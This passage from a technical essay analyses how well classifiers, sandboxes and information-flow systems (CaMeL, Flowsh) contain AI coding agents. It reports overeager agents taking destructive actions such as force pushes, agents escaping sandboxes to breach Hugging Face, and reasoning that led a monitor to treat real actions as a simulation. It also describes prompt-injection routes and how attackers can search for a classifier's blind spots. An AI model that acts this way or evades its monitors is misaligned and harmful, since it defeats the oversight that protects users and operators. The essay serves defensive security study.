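Claude's result is mostly due to the working models. With permission checks off and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left the classifier and the scan with almost nothing to stop. The test is therefore strong evidence that a is low for these attacks, but hardly any evidence about m. The extra controls clearly helped in Codex, where the success rate fell from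 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review, though some of that improvement may come from the sandbox, which full access also removes.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic collected its 52 overeager actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Auto mode let through about nine of them, or 17%. With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. If the miss rate is 17% and misses are independent, an agent that attempts ten such actions over a year has an 84% chance of getting at least one past the classifier.

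In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, it identified that a force push would overwrite a branch's history, but treated the user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

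Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier under more hostile conditions in a two-week pilot with Anthropic, inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of all the attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened auto mode, mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment.

Some of those attacks came from a set that Anthropic never had access to. On that set, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had worked on. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an everyday rate.

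Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes design problems that lead monitors to miss risky actions, though it gives no miss rates of its own. One problem is deciding when to intervene. A monitor that blocks a risky change as soon as the agent writes it will stop a lot of harmless work, while one that waits until the change runs or becomes public has fewer chances to act. Auto mode generally waits. For example, the agent can edit a pipeline's configuration without review, but the classifier should block a commit or push if the change would send secrets somewhere new when the pipeline runs.

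### The April stress test

Ji and colleagues, at universities in Hong Kong and Zurich, reran their 128 requests with auto mode on. They reported that it missed 81.0% of unsafe actions, by far the highest published miss rate for it. The figure is valid for their test, but the test differs from everyday work in important ways.

For each request, the researchers fixed the set of permitted targets in advance by rule. Each request also had very similar targets that the agent had to leave alone. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered one job in a queue that held another with the same ticket number. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 would have affected something outside the permitted set, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142.

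| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that it did not review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

A Claude model labelled the actions as safe or unsafe. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would lower the 81.0% figure only to 79.6%. With auto mode on, the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely, four more than without it.

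The file edits account for 51 of the 115 misses, and they depend heavily on how the researchers built the test. Files in the project folder represented the state of the job queue and the cloud storage. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited those files instead, and the researchers counted this as cancelling a job or deleting stored data. On a real system, editing a local file usually wouldn't delete anything in the cloud. Ji and colleagues point out that some projects keep operational settings in their files. But applying those settings often takes another command, which the classifier would normally review.

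The 70.3% is harder to dismiss, because it concerns actions that the classifier did review. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing it with Anthropic's 17%, since they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The 17% comes from 52 selected actions, although they describe it as a rate for production traffic, so neither figure measures how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. The stress test also covered a single model, ran each request once and used the version available in April.

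Auto mode missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered the widest range, although the mix of tasks explains part of this difference. On production systems and other shared resources, it blocked more unsafe actions but also blocked 34.8% of safe ones, compared with 9.2% elsewhere. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to signs of risk, such as a command with many targets, without establishing whether the user had authorised each one. It could hardly establish this, because the list showing who owns each job is a tool result, and Claude Code leaves tool results out of the classifier's input.

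### The argument that a model's judgement is not enough

The case against relying on a classifier alone has four premises:

1. Text that the classifier reads can influence its verdict.
2. Whether an action is harmful often depends on facts that the classifier doesn't have.
3. An attacker can search for the classifier's mistakes, so its errors under attack aren't random.
4. Nobody has proved an upper limit on how often it is wrong.

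If these premises are true, a classifier can't guarantee that an agent won't do serious harm, though it could still be the best available substitute for permission prompts. Anthropic's designers have a partial answer to each premise.

### Influence on the judge

Anthropic's study of its cybersecurity incidents offers the clearest support for the first premise. The company tested an offline monitor, a model that reviews transcripts afterward, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the working model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

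The same experiment supports Anthropic's approach of withholding persuasive text from the judge. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the agent's reasoning and would have denied 66% of the actions in that incident. In limited tests, Mythos 5 often tried something similar after a refusal, and the classifier blocked that too. After three refusals in a row, a user would have had to decide.

Filtering can't remove every source of influence on the classifier. A misled agent may repeat an attacker's claims in its tool calls, which the classifier reads. The classifier also reads the project's CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic says that an instruction there "steers both Claude and the classifier". This is useful when a team writes "never force push" in its own project, but it also lets the author of a cloned repository address the classifier directly. Claude Code ignores any classifier settings stored in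 a repository, so the author can't use those to grant exceptions. But the published results don't show how well the classifier resists a false claim of permission in CLAUDE.md.

### Facts the classifier does not have

Suppose the cloned project's documentation says developers must download model files with a helper package before running the tests. The package is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. Willison (2026) described this case the day after Anthropic announced the new default, and he was not sure how any version of auto mode could protect against it.

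The agent in the example would have good reason to follow the instruction, because the developer wants the test to pass and many legitimate projects have a setup step like this one. The classifier would receive a command that fits the request. The harmful code is inside the package and appears in neither the user's messages nor the agent's tool calls, so even a classifier with perfect judgement could not tell from them whether the command is safe.

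By default, auto mode blocks commands that download and execute code, except for dependencies declared in the project's own files. If applied strictly, this rule would stop an undeclared helper and give the developer a chance to investigate. But it would also stop the same setup step in a legitimate project, and in a stranger's repository, the stranger may have written the list of declared dependencies. Willison responded by looking again for ways to run agents without access to anything that could cause harm.

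The classifier can also lack more ordinary facts. If the user never mentioned a job called "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier assumes a repository is private unless the repository's address suggests otherwise or the classifier can read evidence that it is public. If the agent checks with a command, the answer is in the command's output, which Claude Code's own review requests leave out. An instruction such as "don't push" can also disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

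One solution is to give the monitor more facts, as Anthropic did after Apollo Research's tests. Adding a repository's current status, for example, is safer than adding whole files, because a stranger has little control over what such a short report contains. Apollo says that a monitor needs enough context to decide well, but that each addition increases cost, delay and the risk of prompt injection.

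The classifier can also block a command when a fact is missing. For example, it blocks a command that deletes a whole folder if the folder's name is in a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation. The agent can then repeat the command with the full path. This avoids a possible miss and adds only a short delay, but it works only when the classifier can detect that something is missing, and in Willison's case the command looks complete.

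### Errors that an attacker can search for

A classifier's average miss rate gives a reasonable idea of how often an overeager agent will cause accidents, because the agent doesn't choose its actions to get past the classifier. Anyone planning an attack can install Claude Code and try different versions in private until one works, so the average is a less reliable guide to deliberate attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues more generally that researchers should test such defences against attackers who adapt to them, because results against fixed attacks can be badly misleading.

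Suppose planted text misleads the working model 5% of the time and the classifier misses 7% of harmful actions. If the errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.07, or 0.35%, of attempts cause harm. But if an attacker first finds a harmful action that the classifier reliably accepts, the miss rate rises to nearly 100% and almost 5% of attempts succeed. The classifier then adds little protection beyond the effort needed to find that action.

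The working model and the classifier can also make the same mistake without an attacker. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, an internal research model decided that it was working on a replica of the internet. Auto mode would have blocked only 7% of its actions. Anthropic thinks this may be because the session looked unusually like a normal security exercise, which the classifier is instructed not to block. The classifier would have made the same mistake as the working model, so multiplying their separate error rates would have underestimated the chance of both failing.

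Anthropic can reply that the attacker's search is harder than it sounds, because the classifier doesn't receive the planted text and so a clever story can't affect it directly. The attacker has to make the agent take an action that looks like part of the user's task, and sending a cloud key to an unfamiliar address will look wrong however good the story was. Apollo's results on unseen attacks also suggest that fixing known weaknesses helps against new ones.

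This reply narrows the attacker's choices, but the attacker can still use harmful actions that look ordinary, like the setup step in Willison's example. In late August, Willison (2026) reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode, which Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. Willison later agreed that the attack exploited a misleading environment and wasn't a classic prompt injection. In a few runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode denied the command. Wrongly blocking a command is usually only a nuisance, but here it kept Claude from limiting the damage.

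### Measured rates and proved limits

Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, wrote that the company should have called its August announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would like it to be true that the trifecta has been defeated, but he asked for more independent confirmation. The figures fall far short of supporting that claim.

No successes in n attempts doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a run of n failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

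(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 720 independent attempts, p is about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs repeated each of 72 scenarios ten times, and a scenario that fails once is likely to fail again. If each scenario counts as one attempt, n is 72 and the bound rises to about 4%. The true bound for attacks like these is probably between the two. Neither figure covers kinds of attack that the testers didn't include.

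Small rates add up when an attacker can try many times. With permission checks off, the average success rate against the Claude models was 0.09%. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 59%

If the success rate is 0.4%, the highest rate consistent with the auto mode result on the more favourable reading, the chance is 98%. To keep the chance below 1%, the success rate would have to be about 0.001% or less. Showing that the rate is this low by testing alone would take around 300,000 independent attempts with no successes.

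Real attempts aren't independent, so most attacks will do less damage than the formula predicts, but an attack that works against many agents running the same product could do far more.

The lack of a proven limit on a classifier's errors isn't by itself a reason to reject it, since human reviewers have no proven limit either and their measured record is much worse. Companies often accept measured risks when they can tolerate the loss. A developer whose agent can only delete branches that a colleague could restore may reasonably decide that auto mode is enough. That decision is harder to justify if a single successful attack would expose the key to the company's storage, because then the number of attempts matters more than the average result. Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends it for tasks where the user trusts the general direction.

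## Limits enforced outside the model

A developer who can't accept even one theft of the cloud key needs a limit that holds when the working model and the classifier are both wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 that showed how this can happen. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials.

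A classifier that compares actions with the user's request had no mismatch to flag, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the agent's environment could have prevented the theft, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing request. Ordinary software can enforce both limits regardless of a model's output.

### The reference monitor

James Anderson set the usual standard for such limits in a 1972 study of computer security for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks each attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another resource, and allows only what a stored policy permits. It has to meet three requirements:

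1. Every access passes through the check.
2. The program being checked can't alter the check.
3. The check is small enough for people to verify that it works.

Command lists and approval classifiers don't meet this standard. A harness can compare the text of `npm test` with its rules, but it doesn't check the files the test runner then opens. A classifier skips some actions by design, text in its input can affect its decision, and it is a large language model, which nobody knows how to verify.

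The operating system is better placed to do the checking. To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks it first. The kernel already enforces the laptop's file permissions this way, but those permissions let the agent read the cloud key. A monitor can meet all of Anderson's requirements and still enforce a bad policy, because the requirements concern only how reliably it enforces the policy. A sandbox uses much of the same machinery to enforce a stricter policy.

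### Restricting files and the network

Before running an agent's shell command, a harness with a sandbox sets limits on it through a facility such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. Every process the command starts inherits those limits. Suppose `npm test` starts a test runner that loads an attacker's file, and code in that file tries to open a cloud key. The command's text doesn't reveal this, but the kernel receives the request to open the key and can refuse it.

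Sandboxes usually have separate rules for reading and writing files. Programs read libraries and settings from all over the disk, so many sandboxes allow most reads and restrict writes to the project and a temporary folder. Claude Code's sandbox does this, as does Codex's default, so the developer has to block the path to an SSH key to keep commands from reading it. One way to do this is to put an empty folder in place of the one that holds the keys.

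The simplest network policy is to block all access. A looser one lets the agent connect only to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved destinations. The agent might then download packages from a registry but couldn't contact an address it found in the attacker's file.

For a command inside the sandbox, this design comes close to meeting Anderson's first requirement. The weak point is the decision to use the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox makes that decision for each command, and Anthropic warns that persuasive planted text or a tired user's click can get a command to run unsandboxed. The second requirement fails if the agent can edit the sandbox's settings, so they have to be stored where the agent can't write. The third can't be met on an ordinary laptop, because the kernel has millions of lines of code. Developers rely instead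 on the many years that attackers and researchers have spent looking for the kernel's flaws.

### Containers, virtual machines and separate computers

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files and the network, but the processes share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let a command escape the container. Anthropic adds gVisor for code that Claude runs in the chat product claude.ai. gVisor handles most of a program's requests before they reach the host's kernel. The code runs on Anthropic's servers rather than the user's computer, and each session gets a new, temporary file system.

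A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Even if a command takes control of that kernel, it can't reach the host without exploiting another flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's own computer. The code can reach a folder the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder, but no other files on the host. Cowork can also share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but no deletions, which would limit the damage if the agent tried to delete too many files during a clean-up.

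Anthropic chose a stronger boundary for Cowork than for Claude Code because office workers use Cowork and would be guessing if asked to approve a shell command, whereas a developer can often tell what the command does.

Running the agent on a separate computer removes the shared hardware as well. The developer copies the project to a rented server or a spare machine and starts the agent there. The developer needs no rules to protect the cloud key, the browser's cookies or other projects, because none of them is on that machine. This protection lasts only until the developer connects the two computers, for example by sharing a folder or giving the remote agent a Git token to push its work.

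### Narrower credentials and brokers

The agent can fix the failing test without the cloud key, but it can't deploy the project without some credential. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do with it. A sandbox controls only whether the agent can reach the resource. In CoSAI's example, an agent's authority specified which reservation service it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on.

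A task-specific credential, such as a Git token that can only add commits to a single repository, limits what the agent may do. The Git host enforces this limit on its own servers, so no command on the laptop can change it.

A short-lived credential limits how long access lasts. If an agent uploads a one-hour token to a shared cluster and nobody notices until the next day, the token will already have expired. Expiry does little against an automated attack, which may need only a few seconds.

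A broker lets the agent use a secret without ever holding it. The steps are simple:

1. A command in the sandbox sends the broker a request with no key attached.
2. The broker, running outside the sandbox, checks the request against its policy.
3. If the policy allows the request, the broker adds the key and forwards it to the cloud service.
4. The broker passes the reply back without the key.

Planted text can't make the agent reveal a key that it never receives. But the broker could become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it uses its own authority for whoever controls the agent. If it forwards every request, an attacker can empty the company's storage without seeing the key. The broker's policy must also restrict actions, for example by allowing uploads to one folder and no deletions.

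Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a token with less authority that lasts for one session. Revoking that token doesn't require changing the user's own credentials.

### Fixed rules for outgoing requests

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, introduced in 2026, restricts outbound requests with fixed rules rather than a classifier that judges whether each request looks like data theft. The rules treat all requests of the same kind alike, so a persuasive web page can't change the result. They also block harmless requests of that kind, and they don't stop planted text from misleading the model in other ways.

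A list of approved destinations is also a fixed rule, but data can still leak through a destination on the list. In January 2026, an outside report showed that files could leave Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own service and reach an account that didn't belong to the user. The sandbox enforced its list correctly, but the list had to include that service for the product to work.

Anthropic now recommends treating each entry on the list as permission to use every function at that destination, where it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. For example, a rule that lets an agent contact a code-hosting site also lets it publish to any account there that it can log in to. Anthropic fixed the Cowork problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. This works because Anthropic knows exactly which requests to its own service are legitimate.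 A developer would have to write a similar check for every other site on the list.

### CaMeL

The restrictions described so far stay the same throughout a session, but the risk of an action depends on what came before it. Information flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity, and restricts each action according to the labels of the data that influenced it.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a system that enforces limits outside the model. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work from the user's request without ever reading outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that can't call any tools. An instruction planted in that text may corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but it can't add a step to the plan.

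This pattern left one gap, as Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledges. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder. The plan is safe, but the email may lead the quarantined model to return an attacker's address. CaMeL deals with this in three steps:

1. The privileged model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
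2. A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Bob's address comes from the email, so it inherits the email's label.
3. Before each tool call, a policy receives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

The policy here might allow emails to trusted recipients and ask the user about any others. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes these policies as ordinary Python functions. CaMeL meets the first two of Anderson's requirements for tool calls, because no model takes part in the decision and every call passes through the interpreter.

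The main evaluations use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the published results for CaMeL with GPT-4o show no successful attacks and 53.6% of harmless tasks completed. An undefended agent completed 83.0%, but 57.7% of attacks on it succeeded. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. In a later rerun with an adapted version, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded and that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Both papers promote rival defences, but both report that CaMeL blocks attacks while greatly reducing the number of harmless tasks completed.

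*Indirect Prompt Injections* also tested a language model that removes suspicious text from tool results. This filter stopped every attack too, and the agent completed 74.1% of tasks. However, the filter may still miss an attack worded in a new way, whereas no wording can add a step to CaMeL's plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the tool results.

CaMeL's data policies matter when the attacker plants false data instead of an instruction. In tests for *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), a strict version of CaMeL stopped all such attacks, while 22.2% to 50.0% got past the other defences. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to define outside a benchmark.

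The guarantee also does not extend from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a team of agents that each ran CaMeL separately. When one agent passed on a summary of untrusted data, the second treated it as part of its user's request, so an instruction planted in the data changed the second agent's plan. In their benchmark for teams, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with a version that kept untrusted data separate as it passed between agents. That version completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

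CaMeL is a poor fit for the failing test because it needs a plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, and a coding agent has to read the error message to decide what to do next. A plan can include branches for results the model expects, but the model can't anticipate every fault in a stranger's code. The interpreter also can't follow what happens inside a shell command. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control adapted to the shell with five models and found no measurable reduction in successful attacks. Other adaptations might do better, but the result suggests CaMeL's protection doesn't carry over to the shell without further work.

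### Flowsh

Kim, Trampert and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere published Flowsh in November 2026. Flowsh applies information flow control to the shell itself. It runs a command in a sandbox, records what the command reads, and checks the command's effects before they reach the rest of the computer or the network.

Each file and network address has a label with two parts. One part says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Flowsh combines the labels of everything that may have influenced a command:

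label of command = label of agent's context + labels of files opened + labels of addresses contacted

The plus sign combines labels into one that is at least as strict as each of them. If any input is untrusted, the result is untrusted. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read anything derived from both. Flowsh attaches the combined label to the command's output and to every file it changes. The labels stay with those files on disk, so a file containing a planted instruction is still marked untrusted in a new session.

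Flowsh handles the two kinds of effect differently because it can undo only one of them. It keeps file changes in a separate layer until the command ends, then applies them if the policy allows. It checks network requests before they leave. In the evaluation, the policy for a request was:

allow if the command's label is trusted, or if the destination is among the permitted readers

An untrusted command could write to a temporary folder and to the task's folder, except for certain sensitive files in the task's folder. It needed approval to change those files or anything outside the two folders.

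Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with three fixed sandboxes and a simpler form of information flow control that treats all shell output as untrusted and secret. They ran each defence three times on 17 office and software tasks and on the 89 shell tasks of Terminal-Bench, using GPT-6.2 Sol. They also built 19 attacks. They assumed that the attacker controlled all of the model's output once the planted text reached the model, so the model's resistance to injection couldn't improve the results.

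| Defence | Office and software tasks completed, with approver | Prompts per completed task | Office and software tasks completed, no approver | Terminal-Bench tasks completed, no approver | Attacks that succeeded, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox (allows everything) | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox (based on Claude Code's settings) | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
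| Strict sandbox (read-only, package sites only) | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Simple flow control | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

The approver in these tests was ideal and never allowed an attack, so the number of prompts per task is more informative than the approver's success. On Terminal-Bench, Flowsh averaged 0.4 prompts per completed task, compared with 9.7 for the lax sandbox. In 39 of 45 attacks, the first prompt was for the attack itself. A developer who rarely sees a prompt may read it more carefully, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether real people make better decisions with Flowsh.

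Forty blocked attacks alone would be weak evidence, since all forty could fail by chance even if such attacks succeeded about 7% of the time. The design is stronger evidence because it blocks a forbidden flow regardless of how the attacker words the planted text. That guarantee depends on correct labels, a complete policy and a sandbox without flaws.

Flowsh took 412 to 982 milliseconds per shell call, compared with 61 to 78 for the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens. The prototype also ends all of a command's processes when the command finishes, which caused 21 of its 86 failures on Terminal-Bench with the approver. Developers would run into this problem too, because they often leave a test server running in the background.

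### Flowsh and the failing test

Suppose the developer labels the cloned project untrusted and public, the laptop's installed programs and the package registry trusted, and the files with the cloud key and Git token readable only by the developer. The developer's request is trusted, so the session starts with a trusted label.

The agent runs `npm test`, and the test runner opens the attacker's file. From then on, the command and its output are untrusted. The agent can still edit the code, because the policy lets untrusted commands write to the project. It can also download a package, because it has read nothing secret. When the test passes and saves its total in `results.txt`, Flowsh keeps the file.

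Suppose that code in the attacker's file opens the cloud key and tries to send it to an outside address. Flowsh records that the command has opened a secret file, and the command's label becomes both untrusted and secret. The address isn't among the key's permitted readers, so the proxy blocks the request. The command is still `npm test`, as in the harmless run, but Flowsh decides differently because the command behaves differently. It would make the same decision if the attacker had misled the model instead. The command couldn't read a key stored in an environment variable, because the sandbox clears the variables that the command would otherwise inherit.

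Pushing the finished fix is harder. Git has to read the token, so the push is also untrusted and secret, and Flowsh asks the developer about it. The developer could avoid the prompt by making the code-hosting site a permitted reader of the token. But Flowsh gives each site a single label, so it then couldn't tell the developer's repository from the attacker's on the same site.

The policy also lets untrusted commands write inside the project, so the attacker's text could lead the agent to delete source files or add a backdoor. If a session contains only trusted text, the policy lets the agent send a secret anywhere, so it wouldn't have stopped the overeager agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token. Kim and colleagues say that removing this exception would catch such leaks but would probably bring more prompts.

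### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

A sandbox restricts the agent, but the developer's other programs keep their usual permissions and may act on files the agent writes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported this kind of weakness in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or accept as safe.

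The Pillar Security researchers needed a developer to trust a poisoned repository. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google considered the two Antigravity findings hard to exploit and didn't patch them, while Cursor and OpenAI fixed flaws in their products. Pillar replied that developers open unfamiliar repositories every day, as the developer in the example did.

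In Anderson's terms, these sandboxes checked what the agent did but not every access that resulted from it. Flowsh protects certain files that other programs are known to execute, but someone has to list those files, and the list changes whenever the developer installs a new tool. A separate computer gives better protection, because the laptop's programs can't access the agent's files until the developer copies them over.

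### Agents that find flaws in the boundary

Every sandbox also depends on software that may have undiscovered flaws. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests used such flaws to get around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no human told them to do this and that they were looking for ways to pass a cybersecurity test.

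The boundary failed at a deliberate exception. The agents' sandbox had no general internet access, but it could contact a service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The service had effectively become part of the reference monitor, though it was a large program that nobody had built for that role. Similarly, in Anthropic's Cowork, the virtual machine held but the proxy that Anthropic had written for permitted traffic failed.

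This incident is weak evidence of how often an agent would attack its sandbox while fixing a test, because the tests asked the models to exploit software, many of the tasks may have been impossible, and the usual safeguards were off. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. But the incident does show that a sandbox's strength depends on what is inside it. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester of a cybersecurity model who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent".

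Someone also has to respond when a boundary fails. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out. One team had seen disallowed internet access in late May. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI paused training of a newer internal model in September after another agent got around its network limits.

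OpenAI has since built more isolated sandboxes, designed so that compromising one service isn't enough to give an agent internet access. It also requires a model to monitor the reasoning of its more capable agents during training and tests. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor can make mistakes, as any model can, but it gives people a chance to stop an agent that has found a way out of its sandbox.

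### Whether the restrictions cost too much

Developers can object that every restriction either blocks useful work or needs constant upkeep, so people will switch it off. The strict sandbox in Kim and colleagues' tests supports this objection. It stopped every attack, but agents running in it completed only 2.2% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and few developers would keep such a tool. More precise systems block less useful work but need more configuration. Willison quotes the CaMeL researchers' warning that users have to write and maintain CaMeL's security policies, and says that having end users think about such policies makes him "deeply nervous".

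Designers also weaken their systems to keep them usable. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) cites FIDES, another information flow system for agents, which can let yes-or-no answers and other small values past a policy because they carry little information. Such exceptions may be reasonable, but the system's guarantee doesn't cover them.

Isolation caused practical problems at Anthropic too. At first, all of Cowork's agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some needed to work with other programs on the computer. Companies complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. So far, Anthropic offers them event logs after the fact instead of live monitoring.

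But a sandbox can also save work. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands could run freely within its limits. Developers who find prompts tiresome have a reason to turn it on. The objection is also weaker for some restrictions. Removing a key that the task doesn't need has almost no downside, as Goel's experiment suggested. A spare computer takes some time to set up but needs no detailed policy.

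These limits interfere most with tasks that need both secrets and untrusted text. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Flowsh completed 21 of 27 runs of such tasks with an approver, but only 6 of 27 without one. It completed all 24 runs of the other office and software tasks with or without an approver. A developer whose unattended agent investigates a live service may therefore have to choose between a guarantee and a finished job. The choice is much easier for the failing test, which needs no secret until the push.

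### The code that comes out

A boundary controls where the agent can write, but not whether what it writes is correct or safe. If planted text leads the agent to weaken a password check in the project, the sandbox allows the change because the agent is permitted to edit that file. If the developer then merges it, the company's servers run the changed code with authority that the agent never had. Flowsh's labels don't help at that point, because Git doesn't store them with the code. Someone still has to review the change, and the company can limit what the deployed program may do.

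A boundary also can't prevent misuse of the access it permits. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised agent in Cowork could still damage everything in the folder the user has shared. A broker that allows uploads will also upload a faulty file. Developers may be able to repair some of this damage from a backup or the project's Git history, provided the agent can't delete them. A person or a model must still judge the remaining actions, such as a deployment, though the boundary leaves far fewer of them.
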